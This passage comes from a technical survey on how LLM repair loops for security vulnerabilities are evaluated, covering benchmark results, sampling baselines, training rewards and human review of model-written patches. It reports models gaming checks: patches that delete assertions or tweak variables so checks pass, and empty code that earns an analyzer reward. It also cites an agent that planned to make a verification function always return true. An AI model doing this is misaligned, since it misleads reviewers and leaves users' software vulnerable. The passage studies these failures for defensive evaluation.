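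These inputs exposed many narrow patches. The three best agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of the tasks but stopped all the related crashes in only 76% to 82%. Even a patch that survives fuzzing may leave the fault in place. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that an attacker may still reach the fault along a path that none of the inputs took.

#### Comparison with a reference fix

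If a correct fix already exists, a script can run it and the candidate on the same inputs and compare the results. Shen and colleagues compare the program's final output. Removing this check from their evaluation would have raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 8.1 percentage points. They examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that all were wrong.

Comparing a candidate fix with a known correct one is mainly useful for research, because a loop repairing a new fault has no correct fix to compare with. The loop can instead compare the patched program with the original on inputs that cause no crash. But a difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because a correct fix sometimes changes the program's behavior deliberately.

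#### Size limits

Many correct fixes are short. The 23 patches in *The History Is the Detector* changed a median of eight lines, and 21 of them touched only one file. A limit on patch size can stop a model from rewriting a program to remove one alert, which matters because large rewrites cause more regressions. But it can also reject a necessary change, and it doesn't catch a one-line suppression or a deleted call to a validation function.

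The limit on how much a revision can change should count added and deleted lines separately. Chen and colleagues define theirs this way, but their pseudocode checks only the change in the program's total length. That check would treat replacing 100 lines with 100 different ones as no change.

### Re-testing crash fixes

AutoPatchBench, a benchmark Meta released in 2025, measures how many crash fixes survive stricter checks. It contains 136 vulnerabilities that fuzzers found in real C and C++ projects, each with a verified fix. Meta tested several models on 113 of the simpler ones, using a basic repair loop. The loop gave the model the call stack and the source code of the functions in it, then asked for a new version of one function. It accepted a patch if the program compiled and no longer crashed on the original input.

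Meta then fuzzed each accepted patch for ten minutes and compared the patched program with a version containing the verified fix. A debugger recorded arguments, return values and local variables in both versions as they processed the same inputs. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the loop accepted patches for 61.1% of the vulnerabilities, but patches for only 5.3% passed these checks, so about nine in ten accepted patches failed them. Results for the other models were similar, with about 60% accepted and 5% to 11% passing all the checks.

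Security experts also reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the ten minutes of fuzzing, and accepted only five. The comparison with the verified fix accepted all five, so it wasn't too strict in this small sample, but it also accepted seven patches that the experts rejected.

The models are old, and the loop assumed that the fault was in the call stack, which is often untrue. Meta also saw more superficial patches when a model retried in the same conversation. It suggests letting the model answer that it can't fix the bug, although this might also reduce successful repairs. Setting up the strict checks takes a lot of storage. Meta recommends about three terabytes for the released benchmark's 142 cases, because each case needs two containers.

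#### Developers' own tests

Developers who fix a vulnerability often add a test that specifies how the program should handle the input that used to crash it. Yu and colleagues used such tests to check patches for 209 vulnerabilities in 20 C and C++ projects. They ran three repair systems, PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent, with both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and each combination attempted every vulnerability five times.

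Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests. Of these patches, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests. The failure rate ranged from 32.3% for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 to 49.8% for San2Patch with the same model.

A bug in PHP shows what the new tests add. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, but it crashed the interpreter. A model's patch raised an error unless both arguments were strings. This stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, but PHP allows a mix of numbers and strings, so the patch rejected a valid call. The developers' new test compared the result with the ten expected numbers and exposed the mistake.

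Yu and colleagues sorted the 1,250 rejected patches by cause:

- 680 violated the program's specification, as in the PHP case.
- 515 changed a different function from the one that the developers had repaired.
- 55 used poor coding practices. For example, one tried to detect integer overflow with a comparison that a C++ compiler is allowed to remove.

Some of the rejected patches may still have been secure. For instance, a developer's test can require a particular error message, and a patch that rejects the dangerous input with a different message would fail that test.

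The tests also missed some bad patches. Yu and colleagues compared the developers' fixes with the 1,702 patches that passed the tests and found that 172 of these patches bypassed a safety check. Some deleted an assertion, a line that stops the program when a condition is false. Others changed a variable just before the assertion so that the assertion would pass. Counting these 172 and the 1,250 that failed the tests, 48% of the patches that had passed the basic checks were bad.

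#### How the experiments compare

Manual review in the AI Cyber Challenge produced similar results. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the patches that had passed every automatic check, 20 of the 53 by Claude Code and 26 of the 57 from the basic repair loop were wrong. Some changed the program's results in ways the tests did not cover. One patch produced wrong edge colors because it mishandled the neighboring pixels that a color conversion depends on. The more accurate competition systems had error rates of 16% to 21%. Zhang and colleagues note that these systems used further measures, such as replaying several crashing inputs, fuzzing the patched program or having a model review the patch.

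The table shows what share of the patches that passed each first check failed a stricter one.

| Experiment | First check | Stricter check | Failed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPatchBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Compiles, original crash gone | Fuzzing, comparison with a verified fix | 91% |
| Yu and colleagues, six combinations | Crash gone, existing tests pass | Developers' new tests | 42% |
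| AI Cyber Challenge, Claude Code | All automatic checks | Manual review | 38% |
| AI Cyber Challenge, more accurate systems | All automatic checks | Manual review | 16–21% |
| PatchBench, average of 11 agents | Original crash gone | Related crashes, program output, unit tests | 45% |
| PatchBench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Original crash gone | Related crashes, program output, unit tests | 39% |

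The experiments used different bugs and checks, so readers can't rank the systems by comparing rows. The PatchBench rows show that the problem persists with much newer models, although that benchmark includes only faults whose fix lies outside the call stack.

The most common mistake in PatchBench was adding a guard near the crash, such as a test for a missing value, that did not cover every route to the fault. This accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, and 47 of 87 such patches from Claude Code. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the underlying fault in place.

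Google's service for automated patches to open-source projects runs basic checks to confirm that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. During the beta phase, Google engineers also review the patches before proposing them to maintainers.

### Attacking each new patch

P2Patch makes the search for further attacks part of the repair loop. It starts from a report of a vulnerability, such as an analyzer's trace from user input to a dangerous operation, and then works as follows:

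1. An attacking agent writes an exploit that works on the original program.
2. A repair agent changes the program until the exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different exploit for the same vulnerability that works on the patched program.
4. If it finds one, the new exploit becomes a permanent requirement, and the repair agent tries again.
5. After at most four rounds of attack, the system replays all the exploits and runs the regression tests.

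Iranmanesh and colleagues tested this on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent broke a patch that had already blocked the original exploit. A loop that stopped once the original exploit failed would have accepted all 41. Some of the new exploits may have been minor variations on old ones, since the system checked only that each one worked and that it did not repeat an earlier command.

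The attacking agent kept finding new holes in later rounds. It succeeded in 41%, 37%, 53% and 50% of the runs that reached rounds one through four, respectively. The later figures are rough because only eight runs reached the fourth round, but in four of those eight, the agent was still finding new holes when the budget ran out.

The full system's final patches also blocked more of the exploits that neither agent had seen, an average of 84.7% per patch, compared with 78.1% when the repair agent worked from the report alone. The difference was larger for attacks that the projects' official fixes had failed to stop, where the average rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. Most of the improvement came from the repeated attacks. Giving the repair agent a single working exploit produced a smaller gain, which was not statistically significant. The full system cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45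 for working from the report alone.

### When the gate rejects only new alerts

An obvious gate for analyzer findings is to reject any revision that adds alerts. Chen and colleagues tested this on 24 short Python and Java programs that already had security checks and tests. GPT-5-Nano revised each program ten times in a row in response to one of four kinds of request: add features, improve performance, strengthen security or follow a vague instruction. The experiment measures how well a gate protects a program during general revisions, not how well a loop repairs findings, because the requests didn't report specific alerts.

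Semgrep counted the critical and high-severity alerts before and after the ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 separately reviewed the programs for weaknesses that Semgrep might miss, such as deleted validation, but was not part of the gate. The table shows the percentage of revision series that ended with more problems than they started with.

| Gate | More Semgrep alerts | More weaknesses found by the reviewer |
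|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| No new Semgrep alerts | 0% | 20.8% |
| All tests pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests pass and no new Semgrep alerts | 0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

The zeros in the first column follow from the design, because the gate rejects every increase in Semgrep alerts. The second column is more informative, and it shows no benefit from the gate.

Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that the gate made hidden weaknesses more common, raising their rate from 12.5% to 20.8%. The evidence for this is weak. Each model revised 24 programs under four kinds of request, so the two rates correspond to 12 and 20 of 96 series. If the gate had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The reviewer's rates would also fit 6 and 10 of 48 series, in which case the probability would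 be about 40%. The series also aren't fully independent, since each program appears in four of them.

They suggest that the model may treat a clean scan as proof of security and then attempt larger changes. The amount of changed code doesn't support this, since the model added and deleted a total of 71,348 lines with the Semgrep gate and 71,998 without any protection.

#### The four-part gate

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the system that Chen and colleagues propose, accepts a revision only if it passes four checks:

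1. All the tests pass.
2. The number of critical and high-severity Semgrep alerts does not rise, and neither does a measure of risk per thousand lines of code.
3. The change stays within the size limit.
4. The security-critical parts of the program are still present.

For the fourth check, the system first lists "anchors", pieces of code that a revision must preserve. It looks for functions with names such as `validate_*` or `sanitize_*`, lines that raise a permission error, and parameterized queries. Searching by name alone would miss a function called `isSafePath`, so the system also traces the path from user input to dangerous operations and records the checks along the way. It immediately rejects a revision that loses a critical anchor, but only issues a warning for a minor one. The model can move a protected function if the new version still provides the same protection.

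This would have caught the deletion of `validate_user_input`. But an anchor that records only a function's name and parameters would not detect a revision that keeps the function but stops calling it or empties its body. Adding a test that sends invalid input to the program would help.

When the gate rejects a revision, the system turns the reason into written advice for later attempts, such as a warning not to delete validation functions. If the retries run out, it returns to the last accepted version and moves on to the next request.

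With this gate, the reviewer found more weaknesses at the end of only two of the 96 series (2.1%). The improvement over the Semgrep gate is too large to attribute to chance. The improvement over no protection is less certain, since chance would produce it about 1% of the time with 96 series but about 11% of the time with 48. Both comparisons depend on a single model's judgment, although Chen and colleagues confirmed three example cases by hand.

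The gate rejected 38.9% of the revisions, and the system completed only 77.1% of the requested changes, compared with 100% without a gate. An unfinished request leaves the program unchanged, so it can't introduce new weaknesses. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the gate with tests and Semgrep allowed even fewer changed lines and still had a rate of 12.5%.

The written advice recovered some of the lost work. Without it, the gate rejected 52.1% of the revisions and the system completed 66.2% of the requests. Chen and colleagues also ran the system without anchors, but they reported only Semgrep's results for that version, not the reviewer's. It is therefore unknown how much of the drop to 2.1% came from the anchors.

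## Measuring how much the loop improves code

Two common errors make repair loops look better than they are. Researchers often score the repaired code with the same analyzer that guided the repairs. They also often compare a loop that calls the model several times with a baseline that calls it only once.

The first error matters because a loop can remove the analyzer's alerts without making the code safer. Lunghi and colleagues found significant gains in all 12 comparisons when they measured by alert count, but in only two when they used an independent judge.

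The second error, which is easier to overlook, is crediting feedback for gains that come from sampling alone. Suppose an analyzer flags 40% of a model's drafts at random. If a script draws four drafts and keeps one without an alert whenever it can, the analyzer will flag only 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% of the chosen programs, although the model never received any feedback. This method is called best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n separate solutions and a ranking rule picks one. The benefit is smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat the same mistake on the same task. Still, a loop should get credit only for what it achieves beyond sampling with the same number of model calls.

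### What published studies leave out

Kadam reviewed 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026 on ways to make model-written code more secure, efficient or readable. The review includes 124 studies of loops that use feedback from tools. Of these, 94 measured whether the code worked, and only 12 measured a quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

The 628 studies report 737 results for individual techniques, 561 of them improvements in the intended quality. For 29% of those 561, the studies don't report the effect on correctness, and for another 25% they report that correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower. Few studies gave the baseline as much computing effort as the technique.

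Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies and extracted the data, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. A second person checked a sample of the entries and disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative in about a fifth of them, so the counts are approximate.

### A test with equal numbers of calls

Kadam then compared an analyzer loop with best-of-n sampling on the same models and tasks. With four model calls, the loop generates one draft and revises it up to three times, using findings from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, which checks for libraries with known vulnerabilities. Best-of-four sampling generates four separate drafts, discards those that fail the public tests, and keeps the one with the fewest findings from the same tools, weighted by importance.

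Sampling uses the analyzers' findings to choose between programs, while the loop uses them to tell the model what to change. The difference between the two results measures how much that feedback helps.

The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Measure | One call | Best of four | Loop with four calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a security issue, by analyzer | 42.67% | 31.23% | 13.79% |
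| Working and secure programs on CWEval's hidden tests | 74.85% | 78.17% | 79.89% |

The first row covers 470 Python tasks from PythonSecurityEval. SonarQube counted the issues, but its reports also include the findings of the three tools that guided the loop, so this score isn't independent. The second row covers the 119 tasks in CWEval, whose hidden tests neither method used.

Each gain has two parts, in percentage points:

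```
Fewer programs with an issue, by analyzer
  from sampling:   42.67 − 31.23 = 11.44   (40% of the gain)
  from feedback:   31.23 − 13.79 = 17.44   (60%)
  total:           42.67 − 13.79 = 28.88

More working and secure programs, by hidden tests
  from sampling:   78.17 − 74.85 =  3.32   (66% of the gain)
  from feedback:   79.89 − 78.17 =  1.72   (34%)
  total:           79.89 − 74.85 =  5.04
```

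A researcher who made both errors would report an improvement of 28.88 points. On the hidden tests, feedback added 1.72 points over sampling, or about two programs out of 119. The two rows cover different tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they lead to very different conclusions about how much the loop improves code.

#### How certain the difference is

Even the 1.72 points could be due to the choice of tasks. Kadam estimated this uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which compares the two methods task by task and recalculates the average difference for thousands of random resamples of the tasks. The middle 95% of those averages form the uncertainty interval.

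For Opus 5.5 on CWEval, the measured difference has a margin of about 5.4 points either side, so the true effect of feedback could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 7.1. The full gain of 5.04 points over a single call is also just within the uncertainty. The analyzer result is much clearer, with a difference of 17.44 points and a margin of about three.

#### Results for other models

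Kadam ran the same comparison on 12 other models. On CWEval, the loop scored higher than best-of-four sampling for 11 of the 13 models, although the intervals published for four of them all include zero. The loop gained an average of 7.1 points over a single call across all 13 models. Sampling accounts for 4.1 of those points and feedback for the other 3.0.

The loop may therefore have a small real advantage on this benchmark. The 11 out of 13 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model worked on the same 119 tasks. The advantage didn't appear on BaxBench. There, the loop did slightly worse than sampling for three of the four models tested and slightly better for Opus 5.5, but all four differences were within the uncertainty.

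The loop did not clearly improve readability either. It removed many of the maintainability issues that the analyzers report, but Opus 5.5, as a judge, rated the loop's programs lower than those from sampling for all four models. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so for three of the four. Human raters found no clear difference.

#### Results with more calls

Four calls is a small budget, and the comparison changes with 16. The table gives the percentage of working and secure programs on CWEval.

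| Model | One call | Best of 4 | Loop, 4 calls | Best of 16 | Loop, 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.85 | 78.17 | 79.89 | 86.29 | 74.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.02 | 48.10 | 53.07 | 51.46 | 55.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.48 | 55.42 | 56.32 | 46.68 | 63.44 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 47.28 | 50.38 | 52.70 | 50.36 | 57.22 |

With 16 calls, sampling was better for Opus 5.5 and the loop was better for Gemma 4 31B, both by more than the uncertainty. Kadam's conclusion that the loop beats sampling only on analyzer counts therefore holds at four calls but not for every model at 16.

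More samples can make the result worse because the ranking rule uses only the public tests and the analyzer findings. Kadam suggests that, with more drafts to choose from, the rule more often picks a minimal program that passes the public tests and has few findings but fails the hidden tests. Gemma 4 31B's results on ordinary programming problems fit this explanation. The model solved 96.06% of HumanEval+ problems with a single call and 90.88% with best-of-16 sampling.

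### Published loops under the same conditions

Kadam also re-tested 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Only one beat best-of-n sampling on its main measure by more than the uncertainty, while 22 did clearly worse. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such wins.

Of the 66 techniques, 29 aimed to improve security. Compared with sampling, 23 of these reduced the number of programs flagged by a rule-based detector, but only six produced more programs that were both working and secure on CWEval.

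The table shows Kadam's versions of three loops discussed in earlier sections. All values except the number of calls are percentages.

| Method | Average calls | Flagged by the detector | Working and secure on CWEval | Working on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 32.59 | 47.85 | 93.83 |
| Best of five | 5 | 26.30 | 57.50 | 89.70 |
| Blyth and colleagues | 4.27 | 28.06 | 52.77 | 77.44 |
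| Dolcetti and colleagues | 5.02 | 23.64 | 54.28 | 86.41 |
| PromSec | 5.36 | 23.25 | 57.81 | 85.65 |

All three loops beat a single call on CWEval, but none was clearly better than sampling, so a study without a sampling baseline could present each one as a success. The loops also solved fewer ordinary programming problems than either a single call or sampling did. The loop by Blyth and colleagues had the largest drop, even though it rejects revisions that make a passing program fail its visible tests.

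### The cost in working programs

In the main comparison, Kadam measured correctness on four sets of tasks, three of which have results for all four models. HumanEval+ adds many hidden tests to the 164 problems in HumanEval. DeepSWE contains 113 larger tasks in software repositories. The later contests are Codeforces programming contests held after July 1, 2026, by which time the training data of all four models had ended. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with one call and with the four-call loop.

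| Model | HumanEval+ | DeepSWE | Later contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.40 → 90.23 | 75.17 → 66.24 | 69.82 → 72.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.27 → 84.86 | 17.96 → 18.62 | 21.94 → 22.71 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.06 → 86.12 | 15.53 → 14.79 | 27.68 → 28.48 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89.16 → 84.11 | 10.17 → 9.38 | 22.99 → 22.34 |

Gemma 4 31B had the largest loss on HumanEval+, at 9.94 points, or about 16 problems. The loop accepted a revision only if it passed the public tests, but those were just the examples in the prompt, so an accepted revision could still break something that only the hidden tests cover.

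The losses on HumanEval+ may overstate how much the loop harms new code. The benchmark's problems have been public for years, so the models may have learned some of the solutions during training, which researchers call contamination. If a first draft reproduces a memorized solution, a revision can easily make it worse.

Another possible explanation is that a model that already solves 96% of the problems has far more room to get worse than to improve. The weakest model on HumanEval+, gpt-oss-120b, improved slightly. Kadam's data can't separate the two explanations.

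On the later contests, no change was larger than the uncertainty of about six points. A smaller loss could have gone undetected, but one as large as Gemma 4 31B's on HumanEval+ would have been visible. On LiveCodeBench, the remaining set, the same model improved from 69.91% to 79.48% on problems published after its training data ended.

Opus 5.5 scored 8.93 points lower on DeepSWE with the loop than with a single run, a loss of about ten tasks, which is larger than the uncertainty. Contamination is a less likely explanation for this loss, because the tasks became public about a month after the model's training data ended. Each "call" in this experiment was a complete run by a coding agent, with analyzer feedback between runs. Best-of-four sampling scored 71.88%, which was also worse than a single run, and the difference between sampling and the loop was within the uncertainty. The loop solved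 fewer DeepSWE tasks than a single run for 11 of the 13 models, mostly by small margins.

### Equal calls are not equal costs

Kadam matched the number of model calls but not the number of tokens, which usually determine the price. This could favor either the loop or best-of-four sampling. The loop stops once the analyzers report no findings, and Kadam's iterative methods used only about 60% of their allowed calls on average, while best-of-four sampling always writes four drafts. But each revision prompt is longer than the original request because it contains the existing program and the findings.

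An exact comparison isn't possible for Opus 5.5 because Anthropic's interface doesn't separately report the number of tokens the model uses for reasoning. Waiting time can also differ, since a developer can request four drafts at once but has to run revisions one after another.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared methods in which a model reviews its own answers with a baseline that samples several answers and chooses the most common one. The experiment used mathematics problems and three small models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each method, Mirzaei counted every token the model generated, including its critiques, and estimated how well the baseline would do with the same number of tokens.

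In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than sampling, and in ten the method was reliably worse. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retries scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below sampling. Reflexion normally has the model decide whether to retry, but the smallest model judged every answer correct, so it never did.

These results concern self-critique, but an analyzer can supply information that the model lacks. Choosing the most common answer also works better for numbers than for programs, since two correct programs can be written very differently, so ranking programs requires tests or some other check.

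In *Correct First, Fast Second*, Tsou and Wu (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write GPU programs and gave it compiler errors, test results and running times as feedback. The model solved 30% of the tasks with up to three rounds of feedback, the same share as with one attempt. In a more elaborate system that chose between several drafts in each round, increasing the number of drafts from one to eight raised the share solved from 3% to 33%.

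Feedback still helped somewhat, since removing the later rounds from the version with four drafts lowered its score from 30% to 20%. However, the test had only 30 tasks, and Tsou and Wu did not match the budgets. They also point to Kevin, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to revise such programs over several rounds, which did better with successive revisions than with separate drafts. Feedback may be more useful than another attempt only when the model is good at using it.

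### When an analyzer supplies the training reward

Errors in scoring do more harm when the score is also a training reward. If that reward is 1 for a program with no alerts and 0 otherwise, this version of the student lookup earns full marks:

```python
def find_student(cursor, name):
    pass
```

The code contains no insecure query because it contains no query at all. A model that learns to omit code this way can easily earn the reward on every task.

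Kadam's review reports that Yao and colleagues, who published the analyzer-based training method REAL in 2025, found that rewarding code quality alone led the model to write empty code or comments. The review also cites a case in which effectively empty output received a perfect maintainability score.

REAL therefore also rewards programs for passing tests. How the two scores are combined matters:

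| Program | Passes tests | No alerts | Average of the two | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working and analyzer-clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Working, with an alert | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the reward is the average of one score for working code and another for having no alerts, an empty program gets the same reward as a working program with an alert. Rewarding only programs that meet both conditions prevents this, but it also gives the model no credit for partial progress, which can slow learning.

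Kadam trained both Gemma models with a reward that required passing tests and no findings, and neither model ended up writing empty code. The table compares each original model with its trained version, using one call.

| Model | Working and secure on CWEval | Solved on HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.48% → 63.23% | 96.06% → 86.73% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 47.28% → 47.43% | 89.16% → 95.30% |

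After training, the larger model was better at secure coding but solved fewer ordinary problems. The smaller model solved more ordinary problems and barely changed on CWEval. When each model could choose the best of four drafts, training reduced the share of programs with an analyzer issue by 8 to 9 points, but the gains on CWEval were within the uncertainty.

Kadam also trained Gemma 4 31B with REAL. With one call, the trained model wrote working and secure programs for 54.38% of the CWEval tasks, up from 47.85% before training. Choosing the better of two drafts from the untrained model achieved 55.40%. Training could still be worthwhile for a model that will write many programs, because it happens only once, while the two-draft method requires an extra draft for every program.

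Tests don't make a reward safe from manipulation. Kadam cites an agent that planned during training to make a verification function always return true. The analyzer can also miss flaws that the tests don't catch, which may be why the smaller model that Le and colleagues trained with REAL eventually got worse on hidden tasks.

### A protocol for a fair test

The following procedure combines Kadam's recommendations with the checks on individual rounds discussed earlier.

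1. **Give every method the same budget.** Compare the loop with a single call and with best-of-n sampling. The sampling method should use the same analyzers and visible tests to choose a program. Record the calls, tokens, running time and cost of each method, including any rounds that the loop did not use.

2. **Score security with independent tests.** Use hidden security tests or working exploits that neither method can access. Report the number of analyzer findings separately, as a measure of compliance with the analyzer's rules. A different analyzer is better than the one in the loop but is still a weak substitute for tests.

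3. **Report correctness for every program.** Give the share that works, the share that is secure, and the share that is both. Count programs that crash or do nothing as failures.

4. **Use enough new tasks.** The tasks should date from after the model's training data ended. The number needed depends on the size of the effect. Uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing the margin on CWEval from 5.38 points to the 1.72 points that feedback added for Opus 5.5 would take about 119 × (5.38 / 1.72)² ≈ 1,160 similar tasks.

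5. **Show every round.** Report how many programs each round repaired and how many it broke. Keep finished programs in the averages, and score the version that the loop would actually return.

6. **Repeat the experiment and publish the results for each task.** Run every method several times and give an uncertainty interval for the difference between the loop and sampling. With the individual results, other researchers can check whether an average gain comes from many tasks or just a few.

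## Human review and over-reliance on model-written fixes

Most repair products leave the final decision on a patch to a person. A careful reviewer can catch mistakes that automatic checks miss, as the manual reviews in the AI Cyber Challenge showed. But a reviewer who approves a patch because it passed those checks adds nothing to them. People over-rely on a system when they trust its output more than its accuracy justifies.

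### How over-reliance arises

A patch from a repair loop usually arrives with a clean scan, passing tests and a clear explanation, which reviewers can mistake for three independent reasons to trust it. The loop revises the code until the scan is clean and the tests pass, so every patch that reaches the reviewer has both, and neither helps to tell a good patch from a bad one. The explanation comes from the model that wrote the patch, so if the model misdiagnosed the fault, the explanation will contain the same error, however clear it is.

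Extra attempts make this worse for faults that the model can't repair. Suppose the model never finds the correct fix for a certain fault, but each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a wrong patch that satisfies the scan and the tests. With one attempt, the reviewer receives a convincing wrong patch 20% of the time. With up to five independent attempts, the chance is

```
1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%
```

The loop filters out the mistakes a person would notice most easily, such as code that doesn't compile, so the wrong patches that remain tend to look reasonable. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities and found that the models often wrote guard code that passed the tests but didn't fix the cause.

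GitHub sells a loop of this kind. According to its *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), an agent explores the code, proposes a fix and reruns the original analysis. It opens a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a project) only after confirming that the alert is gone. The rerun is a sensible check for the agent, but it gives the reviewer no independent evidence, because the agent was working to make that alert disappear.

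### Experiments on people

The best-known experiment on this kind of trust, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), had people write new code for security-related tasks. Participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. According to the review of earlier work in *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), the experiment had 47 participants, the assistant was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, and the assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks.

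Other experiments found little harm, or even a benefit. In 2023, Sandoval and colleagues had 58 people write C code and found only marginal differences. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) puts the increase in security bugs at 10%. In a 2024 experiment by Asare and colleagues with 25 participants, GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems involving memory safety. An assistant's effect therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, and probably on the model too.

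Warnings may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. Biolo and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Serafini and colleagues gave 76 participants a version of ChatGPT set up to recommend MD5, an obsolete and insecure hash function. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' reliance on the model.

Developers reject obviously bad fixes. Steenhoek and colleagues (2025) observed 17 professionals using a tool based on CodeBERT and GPT-4 to find and repair vulnerabilities in production code. According to Biolo and colleagues, only 18% of the tool's alerts and 25% of its fixes were useful without significant problems. Many of the fixes contained placeholder code, which doesn't repair anything. A repair loop with good tests would have removed many of these before a developer saw them, so the study doesn't show how well people spot a wrong patch that passes its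 tests.

#### A pilot experiment on repair

Biolo and colleagues designed an experiment in which participants repair vulnerable Python programs, with or without a chatbot, and can run visible tests as often as they like. When they submit a program, hidden tests run other attacks on the same vulnerability. A patch that passes the visible functional tests but fails any security test counts as a fake fix.

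The study reported so far is a pilot with eight PhD students, who had 20 minutes per program. Each student repaired two programs with a GPT-4o-mini chatbot and two without it, for 16 submissions in each condition.

| Result | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the visible functional tests | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed all the security tests | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
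| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Biolo and colleagues had expected more fake fixes with the chatbot, but the only two came from students working without it. Two cases are too few to support a conclusion either way, since two fake fixes placed at random among the 32 submissions would both fall in the same condition about 48% of the time. The time saving is also uncertain because many sessions in both conditions reached the time limit.

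The students' comments are more worrying than their scores. They reported understanding little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved and relying on the chatbot's output with little verification. Some noticed that changing a single line could make the visible tests pass. The planned main experiment gives 60 freelance developers a choice of newer models and up to 30 minutes per program.

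The pilot still differs from reviewing a repair loop's output, because the students worked on the programs themselves. A reviewer who receives a finished patch has spent less time with the code and has less reason to doubt a passing test. That could make over-reliance more likely, but a fair experiment would give reviewers both correct and wrong patches that had passed the same checks and count how many wrong ones they approved.

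### Who approves a fix in deployed products

GitHub, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe a person reviewing the patches from their products. The evidence they give that person varies.

| Product | How a person approves a fix | Evidence for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Autofix | Reviews a suggestion and applies it | The code change and a model-written explanation |
| GitHub agentic autofix | Reviews a pull request | The code change, after a repeat of the original analysis |
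| Google CodeMender | Reviews, approves and applies the patch | An exploit that confirms the vulnerability, and checks by model judges |
| OpenAI Codex Security | Reviews the patch, which can become a pull request | The patch and details of an attempt to reproduce the vulnerability |
| Anthropic Claude Security | Must review and approve every patch | An explanation, ratings of confidence and severity, and steps to reproduce the vulnerability |

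#### GitHub

GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* describes two versions of autofix. Copilot Autofix makes a single suggestion, which a developer reviews and applies. The agentic version validates its fix, for example by rerunning CodeQL, and keeps trying until it opens a pull request. The rerun uses CodeQL's standard set of queries, so it can't confirm that a fix resolves an alert from a custom query or the larger "security-extended" set. A reviewer who sees that the agent validated its fix could easily miss this exception.

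According to GitHub's *What is an Application Card?*, a suggested fix may leave the vulnerability in place, repair only part of it, introduce a new one or change what the program does. It may also add a dependency on a plausibly named software package that doesn't exist. An attacker could publish a malicious package under that name, so a reviewer should check every new dependency before merging the fix.

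GitHub promotes Copilot Autofix partly as a way to help developers with little training in secure coding. Those developers must also judge whether the fix works. The explanation that accompanies the fix helps them understand it, but a developer who couldn't have diagnosed the fault may also be unable to tell whether the explanation is right.

#### Google

CodeMender began as a research project. In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to an open-source project. A model judge also checked that a patched function still did the same job, and the agent corrected any problems the judge found. By the end of the research phase, open-source projects had received 72 security fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*.

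In the commercial version of CodeMender, the customer's developers approve and apply patches in their usual programming tools, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* explains that, before the repair, CodeMender also builds and runs an exploit to confirm that the vulnerability is real. A successful exploit is therefore strong evidence of a fault, but it doesn't show that the patch is right. Reviewers can test the patch by running the same exploit, and variations on it, against the patched program.

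Review may become more or less effective when customers' developers do it instead of Google's researchers. The developers know their own program better, but many will know less about attacks. The 72 fixes from the research phase are therefore weak evidence of how well they will judge CodeMender's patches.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

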